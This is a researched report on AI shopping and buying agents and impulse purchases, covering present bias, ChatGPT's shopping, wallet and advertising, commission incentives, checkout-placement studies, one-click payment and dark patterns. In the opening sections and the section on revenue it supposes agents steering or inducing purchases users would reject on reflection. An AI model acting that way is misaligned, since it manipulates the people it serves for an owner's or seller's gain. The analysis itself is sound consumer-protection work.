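# AI Shopping Agents and Impulse Buying at the Moment of Decision

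## Impulse purchases and the AI agents present when people buy

AI shopping agents are computer systems that help people choose products or buy products for them through ordinary conversation. They run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to answer in natural language. Instead of comparing lamps across a dozen shop pages, a person can describe the lamp they want to a chatbot, get a short list and, in some services, let the software place the order. These systems work in the moment of decision, the short period when a buyer chooses a product and commits to paying. Sellers have long used that moment to offer things customers had not planned to buy, such as sweets beside the till or insurance on the last page of an airline booking. AI agents could also encourage impulse purchases, or they could help people avoid them.

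An agent can steer a purchase or induce one, and the two are easy to confuse. Steering means changing which product a person buys in favour of someone else's interest, as when an assistant moves a traveller from one suitcase to a sponsored one. Inducement means causing a purchase that would not otherwise have happened, as when an assistant sells a suitcase to someone who only asked about the weather in Lisbon. The traveller loses at most the difference between the two suitcases, while the other person may have spent the whole price on something they had no use for.

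### What makes a purchase impulsive

In early studies of supermarket shoppers, interviewers asked customers at the entrance what they meant to buy, checked their baskets on the way out, and counted anything they hadn't mentioned as an impulse purchase. This test is easy to run, but it classifies far too many purchases as impulsive. If a man saw washing-up liquid on the shelf and remembered that his bottle at home was empty, his purchase would count as an impulse, even though buying it was sensible.

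*The Significance of Impulse Buying Today* (1962), by Hawkins Stern, divides impulse purchases into four kinds by what triggers them. A pure impulse purchase breaks the buyer's normal pattern, for novelty or escape. In a reminder purchase, seeing a product such as washing-up liquid reminds the buyer of a need or an advertisement. In a suggestion purchase, the buyer sees a product for the first time and thinks of a use for it, which may be quite practical. Stern also included planned impulse purchases, in which shoppers set out to buy whatever is on offer. Suggestion purchases matter most for AI assistants, because much of what an assistant does is propose unfamiliar products. Stern also argued that people buy more on impulse when a purchase takes little money, time or effort.

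Dennis Rook's *The Buying Impulse* (1987) changed the definition of impulse buying from whether an item was on the shopping list to the buyer's state of mind. Drawing on people's own accounts, Rook described a sudden and often powerful urge to buy something at once, accompanied by excitement, sometimes inner conflict, and less regard than usual for the consequences. Some buyers told him that goods seemed to call to them from the shelf. Rook's definition depends on the urge and how little thought came between it and the purchase, so an item's absence from a shopping list is weak evidence of impulse buying.

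Stephen Hoch and George Loewenstein's *Time-Inconsistent Preferences and Consumer Self-Control* (1991) treats impulse buying as a contest between desire and willpower. They argued that desire grows when a product is close by or available soon, partly because shoppers start to imagine owning it, and going without it then feels like a loss. Shoppers resist with tactics such as walking away, putting off the decision, or adding up what a small habit costs over a year. They suggested that a purchase is a mistake if the buyer would not have made it when considering it calmly and from a distance.

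An impulse purchase is an unplanned purchase made on a sudden urge, with little thought about the consequences. It is not always a mistake. Someone who buys peonies on a whim on the way home may enjoy them all week, and would have agreed to buy them the day before. Exploiting impulse means profiting from a momentary urge by getting a person to make a purchase they would reject on reflection. Sellers sometimes do this with dark patterns, which are interface designs that lead people into choices they did not intend, but a tempting product at the right moment can be enough.

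### Present bias

People sometimes buy something today that they would have refused yesterday, even though neither the product nor the price has changed. Economists usually explain this by present bias, the extra weight people give to what happens now. David Laibson set out the standard model in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). In its simplest form, a person gives full weight to immediate effects, good or bad, and multiplies the value of all later ones by a fixed fraction, β, whether they come tomorrow or next month.

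A person with a β of 0.7, who gives future pleasures and costs 70% of their full weight, walks past a theatre with seats left for tonight. The show is worth 30 to them now, and the card bill that comes later will cost 40. At the door, the pleasure counts in full and the bill counts as 0.7 × 40 = 28, so the net value is 30 − 28 = 2 and the person buys. If they had decided a day ahead, the show would also have been in the future and would have counted as 0.7 × 30 = 21. The net value would have been 21 − 28 = −7, and they would have declined. Without the bias, the net value is 30 − 40 = −10, so declining fits the person's own values.

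By the same arithmetic, at the door this person buys anything whose pleasure is worth more than 28, but a day ahead they agree only if it is worth more than 40. A show worth 50 is a good purchase even if unplanned, and they would not buy a show worth 20 even at the door. Between 28 and 40, a seller can profit from timing alone, because the person will buy at the door what they would have refused the day before. Plain impatience does not produce this reversal. Someone who discounts by the same percentage for every day of delay gives the same answer on both days, because deciding a day earlier shrinks the pleasure and the bill by the same factor.

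Online orders are a hard case for this account, because the goods come later too. If a jacket worth 30 arrives on Thursday and the bill of 40 next month, the sum at the moment of ordering is already 21 − 28 = −7. If the buyer feels the payment at once, it is worse: 21 − 40 = −19. The model predicts that the person closes the page, yet people plainly do buy on impulse online. (Downloads and items in games are less of a puzzle, since they arrive in seconds.)

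So the urge must come from something the shopper feels immediately, even when the jacket arrives later. It could be the thrill of ordering, a break from boredom, or relief that a tedious search is over or that the offer can no longer expire. Hoch and Loewenstein's imagined ownership would also explain it, since a shopper can feel the loss of a jacket that hasn't arrived yet. In the example, any immediate reward above 7 is enough for the shopper to buy. A thrill worth 10 gives 10 + 21 − 28 = 3, so the shopper places the order.

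Effort is also immediate and counts in full. If finding the card and typing in its number subtracts 4, that 3 becomes −1 and the buyer doesn't buy the jacket. Friction is any step, delay or effort between wanting something and paying for it. An AI agent's conversation may supply the immediate reward, and its handling of the order may remove the effort. The numbers here are only illustrative, and the model doesn't determine whether a given agent will encourage or discourage a purchase.

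### The shopping assistant

A shopping assistant is an AI system that discusses and recommends products while a person is deciding on a purchase. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT is one current example. *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the present version in March for users on the free and individual paid plans. People describe what they want, or upload a picture of something similar, and then narrow the results through conversation. ChatGPT shows products side by side with their prices, features and reviews. Merchants supply catalogue data and promotions through a shared technical standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Target, Sephora and Best Buy were among the retailers connected at launch.

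OpenAI promised shoppers faster decisions and merchants "higher-intent shoppers who are closer to making a decision". If the second promise is accurate, many shoppers will arrive already meaning to buy a particular kind of product, such as a vacuum cleaner. An agent then has plenty of room to steer which vacuum cleaner they choose but less room to induce them to buy one, though it might still induce them to buy something else.

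Assistants differ a good deal in how firmly they advise. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real product questions, three times each, to ChatGPT, to Google's chatbot Gemini and to AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's search results. Among the answers that recommended a product, 79% of ChatGPT's expressed a first-person preference, such as "my pick", compared with 7% of Gemini's and 2% of AI Overviews'. ChatGPT also called a product "best" in 73% of these answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews. A named favourite probably ends a search sooner than a list does, and on the reasoning above, ending the search is itself a reward. The researchers did not measure purchases, so their results don't show whether the firmer tone sells more.

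ChatGPT's service for buying products inside the chat is separate from its product search, and has had an unsettled history. OpenAI introduced the service, called Instant Checkout, in September 2025. TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* reports that it let American users buy from Etsy sellers, with merchants on the shop platform Shopify due to follow. Six months later, OpenAI wrote that the first version had not been flexible enough and that merchants could use their own checkouts instead, though TechInformed found that OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners. By November 2026, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative*, citing Gulf News, reported that the initiative was over.

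For most users in late 2026, ChatGPT finds products but the retailer handles payment. Customers of Shopify merchants can pay in the merchant's own store through a browser window inside the ChatGPT app. Walmart runs its own app within ChatGPT, where customers can link their accounts, use their loyalty benefits and pay through Walmart.

### The buying agent

A buying agent chooses products or completes purchases on a person's behalf. OpenAI's "dots", personal agents that carry out tasks for their users, gained this ability on 13 November 2026. OpenAI first offered its payment service, ChatGPT Wallet, to American subscribers on Pro, a paid ChatGPT plan, in partnership with American Express, Mastercard and Visa (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026).

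The user adds a card once and asks a dot to help with a purchase. Before paying, the user reviews the items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a payment token that stands in for the card's number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop handles the real details. The shop remains the seller and still controls prices, delivery and returns, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026).

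OpenAI presents the wallet as the missing last step of shopping in ChatGPT. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), citing CNBC, quotes Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's products for monetisation and payments, on users who have found "something they're really excited to buy" and on wanting to "get them through to that endpoint". The theatre-goer was also excited and had a short path to payment when buying the ticket. The review screen offers some protection because it shows the buyer the total. The fingerprint check protects against thieves more than against impulse, because it confirms who is buying when the urge to buy is strongest.

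For now, the dot does the shopping and the person makes the final decision, but OpenAI expects that to change. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, quotes the company's plan for users to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on spending, product category or time period. People would then make their decisions earlier, which could help. A person who sets a limit on Sunday for the week ahead is in the same frame of mind as the person who refused the ticket. But a $200 limit on clothes does not settle whether they want a particular jacket, and an agent could spend the whole $200 on things its user never considered.

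Agents also cannot shop everywhere. Steele notes that Amazon moved in October 2026 to block Meta's assistant, Muse, from shopping on its site, and that United Airlines announced restrictions on agents in the week of the wallet's launch. Retailers may have several reasons for restricting agents, including the commercial one that they cannot tempt customers who never see their pages.

### How the agents earn money

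Advertising in ChatGPT is less than a year old. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, date the pilot to January 2026 and mention reports that revenue reached a yearly rate of about $100 million within six weeks. OpenAI dates the launch to February. By the end of August the yearly rate was $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Hale (2026) reported in *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* that a September deal opened the system to Amazon's advertisers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October, reports that ads are available in 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns.

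The advertisements appear below ChatGPT's answers, each with the advertiser's name, a headline, a line or two of text, a picture and a link. OpenAI does not show them to subscribers to its Plus, Pro and business plans or to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, according to *Ads in ChatGPT*, its help page for advertisers. That leaves users of the free service and Go, a cheaper paid plan. OpenAI says that the advertisements do not influence the answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), which compares several companies' policies, found no publicly documented service that auctions space inside the generated text itself. Google uses its existing advertising auctions to sell space above and below its AI Overviews and, in some markets, within them. Anthropic has promised to keep advertising and paid product placement out of its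 chatbot, Claude.

OpenAI uses an auction to choose which advertisement a ChatGPT user sees. The system weights each bid by the ad's estimated relevance to the conversation, and the winner pays a price that depends on the runner-up. OpenAI has not published its formula, but auctions of this type commonly work as follows. One shop bids $5 a click with a relevance score of 0.4, and a second bids $3 with a score of 0.8. Multiplying bid by relevance gives 2.0 and 2.4, so the second shop wins despite its lower bid. It pays just enough to stay ahead of the first, which is $2.50 a click (2.0 ÷ 0.8).

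Advertisers can pay for views or clicks, or ask the system to aim for conversions, which are actions such as a completed purchase. A conversion count is a poor guide to an advertisement's influence because it includes people who would have bought the product anyway, along with those who switched brands because of the advertisement and those who would have bought nothing without it.

Commission works differently because the assistant's owner earns money only when somebody buys. OpenAI's Instant Checkout used this model, with OpenAI taking a fee on each completed sale, according to Times of AI. The owner earns nothing when the assistant tells a user to keep the coat they already have. The owner therefore gains from inducing purchases as well as from steering them, and if every shop pays the same rate, inducing purchases is more profitable.

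Retailers can also use assistants to sell their own goods. Examples include Walmart's app inside ChatGPT and two newer products. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which people can talk to after clicking an advertisement. Business Agents, which answer questions about one company's goods, followed in November for eligible American firms, EconoTimes reported. Like a shop employee, a retailer's assistant works for the retailer, which has no reason to mention a rival's cheaper product and sells more with every extra item in the basket.

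A subscription brings in the same money whether or not the user buys anything, so in principle it is the least troubling arrangement. But only a minority of users subscribe. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September 2026, according to Inquisitr, compared with 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one in twelve. Some paying users also still see advertisements, including subscribers to ChatGPT's Go plan.

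At the end of 2026, though, OpenAI's wallet is available only to Pro subscribers, who see no advertisements. OpenAI calls the Pro release a limited start. If it extends the wallet to Go subscribers or free users, the same person could see an advertisement, talk to the advertiser's agent and pay with a fingerprint without leaving ChatGPT.

### How many people buy this way

Shopping is a small share of chatbot use but still a large activity in absolute terms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, citing the largest published measurement of ChatGPT use, report that requests for product and service recommendations made up about 2% of conversations in 2025. *CHO-Bench* (2026), a study of how chatbot advertisements are ranked, draws on a collection of 3,602 advertisement sightings across 127,801 American ChatGPT conversations, or fewer than three per hundred. Advertisements were more common when users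 asked for a product recommendation, appearing in 10 to 14% of those sessions.

Surveys, which count people instead of conversations, give far higher figures. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30 to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research products and that roughly 23% made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. In a July 2026 survey of 2,338 American adults, 57.5% of those who used AI at least occasionally had at some time bought something on a chatbot's recommendation, and the same share had decided against a purchase because of what a chatbot told them.

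*Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) explains why the two survey results do not show that inducement and restraint balance out. The survey asked whether each thing had ever happened, and even an unlikely event becomes likely over enough conversations. If a person has probability q of acting on the advice in any one conversation, the chance that they do so at least once in m independent conversations is 1 − (1 − q)^m. With q at 5%, that chance reaches 58% after seventeen conversations. The answers also leave out what the person would have done without the chatbot. Somebody who bought the recommended kettle may have needed one anyway, and somebody who "decided against a purchase" may have bought a different kettle the same afternoon. To measure inducement, a researcher would have to randomly give an assistant to some shoppers and not to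 others, then compare the two groups' total spending.

Records of real conversations do not fill the gap either. Tannenbaum, whose company helps brands gain visibility in chatbot answers, examined 67 purchase-related exchanges from 2023 to 2025. The assistant offered options, places to buy or a conditional preference in 52 of them. Only 18 contained a later message from the user about the same purchase, and none of those 18 included a report that the user had bought anything or given up the idea. An AI system labelled the exchanges without any human check, so the counts are rough. By these counts, the assistant never advised a user to drop or postpone the purchase. That is suggestive, but three quarters of the exchanges were about hotels, travel and leisure, and people asking for a hotel are seldom looking for advice against the trip.

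## Goods at the till and payment in one click

When a supermarket moves a product without changing it or its price, or an online shop cuts the number of steps it takes to pay, researchers can compare what people bought before and after. This gives a better estimate of inducement than the chatbot surveys do.

The till is the best-studied position for goods in a shop. Every customer has to pass it, and many wait there with nothing to do. *The retail food environment following a mandatory healthy checkout policy*, a study of a Californian law, notes that manufacturers pay shops for checkout space and that 36% of American adults buy food or drink they find there.

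### Taking sweets away from the till

Between 2014 and 2016, six large British supermarket chains chose to cut back the sweets, chocolate and crisps at their checkouts. Three announced clear rules for every till, while the other three made vaguer promises. In *Supermarket policies on less-healthy food at checkouts*, Ejlerskov, Sharp and colleagues (2018) treated these decisions as a natural experiment. Their main data came from about 30,000 households that scanned all the food they brought home. The scans did not record where in the shop an item was displayed, so the researchers counted only the small packs that tills usually carry, such as chocolate up to 125 g and crisps up to 50 g.

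For each chain, the researchers projected the trend from the year before the change into the year after it, then compared this forecast with what households bought. They used three chains that kept their policies the same to account for Christmas and other swings in the market. Across the six chains that made the change, purchases were 17.3% below the forecast in the first four weeks, or about 157,000 fewer packs for each percentage point of a chain's grocery market share. After a year, purchases were 15.5% below the forecast.

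Both figures depend heavily on the forecast, and only the immediate reduction is fairly well supported. In five of the six chains, households bought more of these packs in a typical four-week period after the change than before it, though less than forecast. For the main analysis, Ejlerskov and colleagues mostly compared each chain with the comparison chain whose earlier sales were most similar. When they used the average of all three comparison chains instead, the immediate reduction remained, but the reduction at one year shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Even in the main analysis, only two of the six chains had a clear reduction after a year.

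Some of the drop may also come from shoppers switching to larger packs. The researchers had no data on these, so they would have counted a switch from a chocolate bar at the till to a large bag in the sweets aisle as a reduction.

Household scanners miss the many checkout snacks that people eat before they get home, so the researchers also used a panel of about 7,500 people who logged these purchases on their phones. Allowing for market share, supermarkets with a checkout policy sold 76.4% fewer packs of these snacks than supermarkets without one. A larger effect is plausible because snacks eaten on the way home are more likely to be impulse purchases, but this evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the 17.3% figure. The researchers had data only for 2016 and 2017, with none from before the policies, so they could only compare different shops with one another.

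Only two types of store in that comparison had no policy, and one was a chain's small convenience shops. In 2016 those shops sold about 42 million packs per percentage point of grocery market share, while the same chain's large stores, which had a policy, sold about 3.5 million. A checkout policy is unlikely to explain a twelvefold gap, since people go into convenience shops to buy something to eat straight away.

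### England's placement law

In October 2022, England made restrictions of this kind compulsory. *The Food (Promotion and Placement) (England) Regulations 2021* cover shops with at least 185.8 square metres of sales floor that are run by businesses with at least 50 employees. These shops may not display certain packaged foods high in fat, sugar or salt near the entrance, at the ends of main aisles, or within two metres of a till or queue, unless the food is inside an aisle. They can still sell these foods at the same price elsewhere in the shop.

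Researchers at the University of Leeds evaluated the law with sales records from the large chains. *Protocol for a quasi-experimental analysis* (Jenneson, Pontin and Ennis, 2025) describes their plan to compare 160 English stores from each chain with 50 in Scotland and Wales, where the law does not apply. The University of Leeds' *Positive impact of supermarket junk food restrictions revealed* reports that, across three chains combined, restricted products fell from 20 to 19 of every 100 items sold. The researchers estimate that this meant two million fewer restricted products sold a day. Two of the chains had a clear drop when the law began, and the third had no significant change.

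Shops had changed their displays far more than that. For *The extent of location-based promotions of less healthy food and drink* (Hill and Marcheselli, 2025), people wearing video-recording glasses visited 23 stores before and after the law. Restricted products fell from 38% of the display space in the regulated positions to 6%. At the tills, their share fell less, by ten percentage points from 33%. Shops gave the freed space to products the law does not cover, including alcohol, household goods and other kinds of food, while healthier versions of the restricted foods gained no space overall.

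The restricted goods often reappeared nearby. Retailers told the Leeds team that they had lengthened aisles, put free-standing displays in unregulated spots and moved whole sections of ready-to-eat food to the back of the shop. Kininmonth, Stone and Jenneson (2026), in *It was a force for good but…*, found that retailers kept promoting restricted products while complying with the law. Retailers also reported very little enforcement.

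The two studies covered different stores, but together they suggest that shoppers buy most biscuits and crisps from the ordinary shelves, having gone looking for them. Purchases at the till could therefore have fallen a lot even if the overall share fell only a little.

The Leeds team argue that rising prices do not explain the drop, because inflation would have acted gradually and sales fell suddenly. Recipe changes are harder to rule out. Three of the four retailers they questioned said the law had altered their plans for reformulating products. A biscuit with enough sugar removed leaves the restricted group, so the group's share of sales can fall even if shoppers keep buying that biscuit. On the other hand, some chains also rearranged their Scottish and Welsh stores, which would make the law's effect look smaller in a comparison with those stores.

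The law also covers the online equivalents of these positions. A supermarket may not offer restricted food on its home page, in a pop-up, on a checkout page, or while a customer is looking at unrelated products. It may include the food on a customer's favourites page only if the customer has bought it before or marked it as a favourite. The regulations define an online marketplace as any software used to offer the business's products to consumers. That definition seems broad enough to include a supermarket's own shopping assistant, but the restricted positions are mostly pages, and a chat has no obvious equivalent to the end of an aisle.

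Neither evaluation tested this half of the law, because Jenneson and colleagues left out online sales and Hill and Marcheselli looked only at physical shops. The placement rules may be repealed before anyone fills this gap. In its July 2025 health plan, the government said it expected to repeal them in favour of regulation "focused on outcomes", according to Food Manufacture's *HFSS promo ban to be ditched* (2025). By January 2026 its plans included compulsory reporting and targets for sales of healthier food, as the grocery research body IGD describes in *HFSS is back in focus* (2026).

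### Adding a healthier snack or removing the other one

A shop could instead leave the chocolate where it is and put something healthier beside it. The largest Dutch supermarket chain tried this in 2015 with displays of fruit, vegetables, nut bars and water at about half the tills in each participating store. Huitink, Poelman and colleagues (2020), in *Can unhealthy food purchases at checkout counters be discouraged*, compared 15 of these stores with nine that had no such displays. Sales of unhealthy checkout snacks fell from 1.9 to 1.7 per 100 customers in the stores with displays and from 1.5 to 1.4 in the others, so the displays had no detectable effect on those sales. The healthier snacks sold at 0.2 per 100 customers.

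*Can Healthy Checkout Counters Improve Food Purchases?* (2020) reports two more experiments by the same team. In one, two stores kept their usual snacks and added vegetables or unsalted nuts at the end of the conveyor belts. Daily sales of the healthier products rose from 4.2 to 7.8 per 1,000 customers at full price. A discount of about 15% made no significant further difference. Sales of the less healthy snacks also rose, from 15.4 to 18.1. The control period lasted only two weeks, so this second increase may be due to chance or the season, but there is no sign that customers were replacing less healthy snacks with healthier ones.

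In the other experiment, a single store replaced all 38 of its less healthy checkout snacks with 28 healthier ones for eight weeks. Weekly checkout snack sales fell by more than half, from 24 to 10 per 1,000 customers. This is consistent with the till inducing people to buy snacks. If it had only affected which snack they chose, most of them would have bought the nuts or fruit instead, and sales would have stayed near 24.

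Other explanations are possible. The store had no comparison shop, the new range was smaller, and customers could still buy chocolate from the sweets aisle, where the researchers did not count it. Still, removing the usual snacks was the only approach the Dutch team tried that reduced purchases at the till, while adding healthier snacks mostly gave people more to buy.

### Paying in one click

With one-click payment, a customer stores a card and address once and can then order with a single button, without reviewing a basket or filling in a form. Amazon introduced the feature in 1997 and held a US patent on it from 1999 to 2017. Removing these steps should lead customers to complete some purchases they would otherwise have abandoned, as in the example of the jacket, and it may also make spending easier to forget. Unal and Park (2021), in *Fewer Clicks, More Purchases*, cite an experiment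 by Dutta and colleagues in which people who paid in one step remembered less of their past spending than people who paid in several.

Unal and Park studied an Asian retailer, known mainly for shoes and clothes, that launched one-click buying on its website in January 2017. They had records for 977 customers who signed up that year and 17,229 who did not. Those who signed up were already spending more beforehand, $14.98 a month compared with $6.21 for the rest. The researchers therefore paired each of them, where possible, with a customer who had not signed up but had seemed about as likely to, based on past purchases, browsing, age, region and other details. Across the 801 pairs, monthly spending rose from $11.61 in the year before to $17.32 in the year after for one-click customers, and from $11.17 to $12.50 for the customers they were paired with.

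From these pairs, Unal and Park estimated that one-click buying raised spending by 17.4% over twelve months, with the largest increase, 29.7%, in the first three months. Unal and Park (2023) later published a revised version with much higher figures. Lee (2023), in *One-click checkout increases spending and engagement, shows study*, reports them as 28.5% more spending over fifteen months and 43% more frequent orders. The earlier version had estimated that order frequency rose by only 5.1%.

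Much of this difference seems to come from how the researchers calculated percentage changes in the earlier version. They took logarithms of each customer's monthly figures after adding 1 to every figure, because zero has no logarithm. Adding 1 makes percentage changes look much smaller when the figures are small. An increase from 0.35 to 0.49 orders a month is 40%, but an increase from 1.35 to 1.49 is only about 10%. The earlier paper also contains estimates without logarithms. Relative to average spending and orders beforehand, these amount to about 30% more spending and 40% more orders, close to the published results.

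A bigger doubt is that people may sign up when they already plan to spend more. Somebody who is about to replace half their wardrobe has a good reason to register for faster payment, and their spending would have risen anyway. Unal and Park compared early adopters with people who signed up a few months later and got a similar result, 28.4% over three months. This comparison accounts for the kind of person who signs up, but not for the timing. Unal and Park acknowledge that they cannot rule out self-selection. ChatGPT Wallet keeps a review screen, so the one-click results are at best a rough guide to its effect.

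Customers might also have spent some of the extra money anyway. Their spending in the retailer's physical shops did not fall, so they were not just moving those purchases online. But the researchers could not see what the customers spent elsewhere, and Lee reports that they suggested some of the money would otherwise have gone to competing shops.

Unal and Park doubt that impulse explains much of the increase. One-click customers visited the website 18.5% more often and bought from a wider range of categories, which the researchers attribute to a more pleasant shopping experience. Customers who tended to buy the same things repeatedly increased their spending more than those who liked to try new products, which fits reordering better than impulse. But more frequent visits are hardly evidence against impulse, since each visit is another chance to see something tempting.

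They also checked returns, reasoning that people send back things they regret buying. They reported that the number of returned products rose by 1.4% and the proportion of purchases returned by 0.8%. They called this limited evidence of impulse buying because spending had risen much more. But the same logarithms shrink these figures. Customers had returned an average of 1.57 products in the year before, or 0.13 a month, and at that level a reported rise of 1.4% could mean that the actual number of returns rose by more than 10%.

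Returns are a poor measure of regret. People send back shoes they wanted if the shoes don't fit, and they keep things they regret buying because returning them is a nuisance. Unal and Park did not ask customers whether they regretted their purchases.

The supermarket studies have even less evidence to work with, because hardly anyone returns a chocolate bar. A parent might have bought one of the missing bars to quiet a child in the queue and regretted it by the time they reached the car, while another bar might have been the best part of somebody's journey home. The sales records show only that fewer bars were sold. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to ask shoppers what they wanted before they reached the till, or how they felt about the purchase a day later. The Leeds team did survey nearly 2,000 shoppers, and 56% had not noticed any change in the shops. Most evidently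 did not miss the sweets by the till very much, but people rarely think about a bar they never saw, whether they would have enjoyed or regretted it.

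## Dark patterns and the line between persuasion and exploitation

A supermarket that puts chocolate beside the till tempts its customers without misleading them. They can see the bar and the price, and refusing takes no effort. An online shop has more control over the moment of decision. It chooses what customers see before they pay, which boxes it ticks for them, and how it words the button for refusing. Some shops use that control to sell people things they did not want.

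The designer Harry Brignull named such tricks dark patterns in 2010. Some lead people into choices they did not intend, such as paying for insurance because they missed a pre-ticked box. Others lead people into choices they would not make if informed and unhurried. Someone who buys a jacket because a countdown timer is running out means to buy it, but might have decided otherwise with an hour to think.

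Scholars disagree about the term "dark patterns". Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, reserve it for interfaces whose designers "knowingly" confuse or manipulate people. Leszczyńska, in *Public Perception and Unfair Trade Practices in the Digital Era*, avoids it because it already contains a moral judgement. This concern is reasonable because researchers usually identify dark patterns by their appearance, which does not show whether a design left a given customer worse off.

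### Five designs that act at the checkout

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) is the largest count of dark patterns in online shops. The researchers used software to visit 11,286 English-language shopping websites, add products to the basket and continue towards payment as a customer would. The software saved the text from the pages it visited and grouped similar pieces, and the researchers then searched these groups for dark patterns.

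Countdown timers and scarcity notices both hurry the buyer. The timers count down to the end of a discount or of the shop's promise to hold a basket, and the notices show that only a few items remain or that demand is high. Preselected extras rely on inattention. One florist added a $3.99 greeting card to the basket even when the customer had asked for no card. In drip pricing, the shop reveals a compulsory fee only after the buyer has chosen a product and perhaps typed in an address, so walking away means wasting that effort. The fifth design, often called confirmshaming, words the refusal so that people feel foolish choosing it, as in "No thanks, I like paying full price". It appeared mostly in pop-ups that offered a discount in return for an email address.

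| Design | Times found | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Low-stock notice | 632 | 581 |
| Countdown timer | 393 | 361 |
| Refusal worded to shame | 169 | 164 |
| Dearer version preselected, or pressure to buy dearer or related products | 67 | 62 |
| Product added to the basket without consent | 7 | 7 |
| Fee revealed just before payment | 5 | 5 |

Mathur and colleagues found 1,818 dark patterns of all types on 1,254 sites, or 11.1% of the sites they checked, and popular sites were more likely to have them. They call this a minimum because their software read only text and visited only product, basket and checkout pages. Their count of fees revealed late in the purchase is probably much too low, because the software reached the checkout from only 66 of 100 product pages in a trial, and shops often don't show these fees until the customer has entered delivery or billing details.

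The researchers also checked whether the notices were true by returning to the sites every four hours for five days. Of the 393 timers, 157 were false because either the clock restarted with the same offer or the offer remained available after the clock ran out. The researchers found only 17 of the 632 low-stock notices to be false, but a false stock count is much harder to detect from outside than a false timer, which anyone can check by waiting for it to reach zero. To expose an invented stock figure, they had to find code that lowered the number on a schedule or picked it at random, and they set aside all the sites where the number had not changed between visits. Most of the other low-stock notices could be true or false.

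Mathur and colleagues also counted true notices as dark patterns, so 11.1% is a weaker lower bound than it first appears. A shopper who buys a coat after seeing a true notice that two are left, and who would still have bought it after a night's sleep, has made an informed choice.

Features that encourage impulse buying are more common than dark patterns, and many are harmless. Mathur and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Moser and others checked 200 shopping websites by hand and identified 64 such features, including customer reviews, discounts and quick add-to-basket buttons. Most of these are not dark patterns. Free returns, for example, encourage people to buy before they have decided, but also let them send the product back if they change their minds.

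### How much they change what people buy

Luguri and Strahilevitz offered Americans a data protection and identity theft plan. A control group could simply accept or decline. Other participants faced mild or aggressive dark patterns, such as hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing. According to slides that Strahilevitz (2022) presented to California's privacy regulator, 11% of the control group accepted the plan, compared with 26% of those who faced mild dark patterns and 42% of those who faced aggressive ones. If people who quit partway through the experiment are counted as refusing, the last two figures fall to 25% and 37%.

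This is unusually direct evidence of inducement, because participants had no other plan to switch to. If the 11% who accept when simply asked would also accept under pressure, then the aggressive design caused 26 of every 37 acceptances it received. However, the participants had not gone shopping for a plan, and a survey is a poor guide to how long people put up with such treatment in a shop they can leave.

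In August 2015, the ticket marketplace StubHub tested drip pricing on several million customers, in an experiment that Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analyse in *Price Salience and Product Choice*. StubHub had been showing prices with all fees included. For the experiment, it showed a randomly chosen half of its American visitors only the seller's price, then added its own fee of about 15% at the checkout. A ticket listed at $100 therefore cost about $115.

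Customers who saw the fee late were about 14% more likely to buy and spent about 21% more, according to the website Deceptive Patterns' summary of work by Blake and colleagues. Together, these figures imply that the average purchase cost about 6% more (1.21 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 1.06). Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the extra revenue to people choosing more expensive tickets. They call this a minimum because the additional buyers tended to choose cheaper seats, which lowered the average. Customers who would have bought anyway must therefore have chosen tickets that were, on average, more than 6% more expensive.

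So showing fees late led more people to buy and led buyers to choose more expensive seats, on which StubHub earned a larger fee. The overall increase in purchases may be smaller than 14%, since some of the additional StubHub buyers might otherwise have bought a ticket for the same concert on another site.

Blake and colleagues also tracked what people clicked. Customers who saw full prices tended to leave before opening any listing. Those who saw the fee late tended to leave at the checkout or go back to look at other tickets, often more than once. Many people evidently noticed the fee, but comparing tickets had become harder. Late fees affected experienced customers too, but less. A 2012 StubHub experiment gave similar results when late fees were the site's normal practice, so surprise at a new system does not fully explain the 2015 effect. After the 2015 experiment, StubHub moved the whole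 site to late fees.

Revealing a fee late does not always raise sales. Blake and colleagues describe a study of more than 34,000 online customers of a German cinema, which hid its surcharge for 3D films until the checkout. More customers started a purchase, but more also dropped out when they saw the full price, and the two effects cancelled out. A cinema customer with one film in mind only has to decide whether it is worth the surcharge, whereas a StubHub customer who wants to reconsider has to return to a long list of tickets and add the fee to each one.

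The evidence is thinner for notices that hurry the buyer. In *Dark patterns in online shopping*, Sin, Harris and colleagues (2022) showed more than 1,200 people a page for a cholesterol supplement and asked them to rate their urge to buy it from one to seven. The average was 3.78 without any sales cue, 4.22 with a notice that only five were left, 4.31 with one about high demand and 4.38 with a customer testimonial. The differences were small, and nobody bought anything. Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) report in *SusBench* that an experiment by Koh and Seah did find that false timers and low-stock messages increased purchases, especially among older people.

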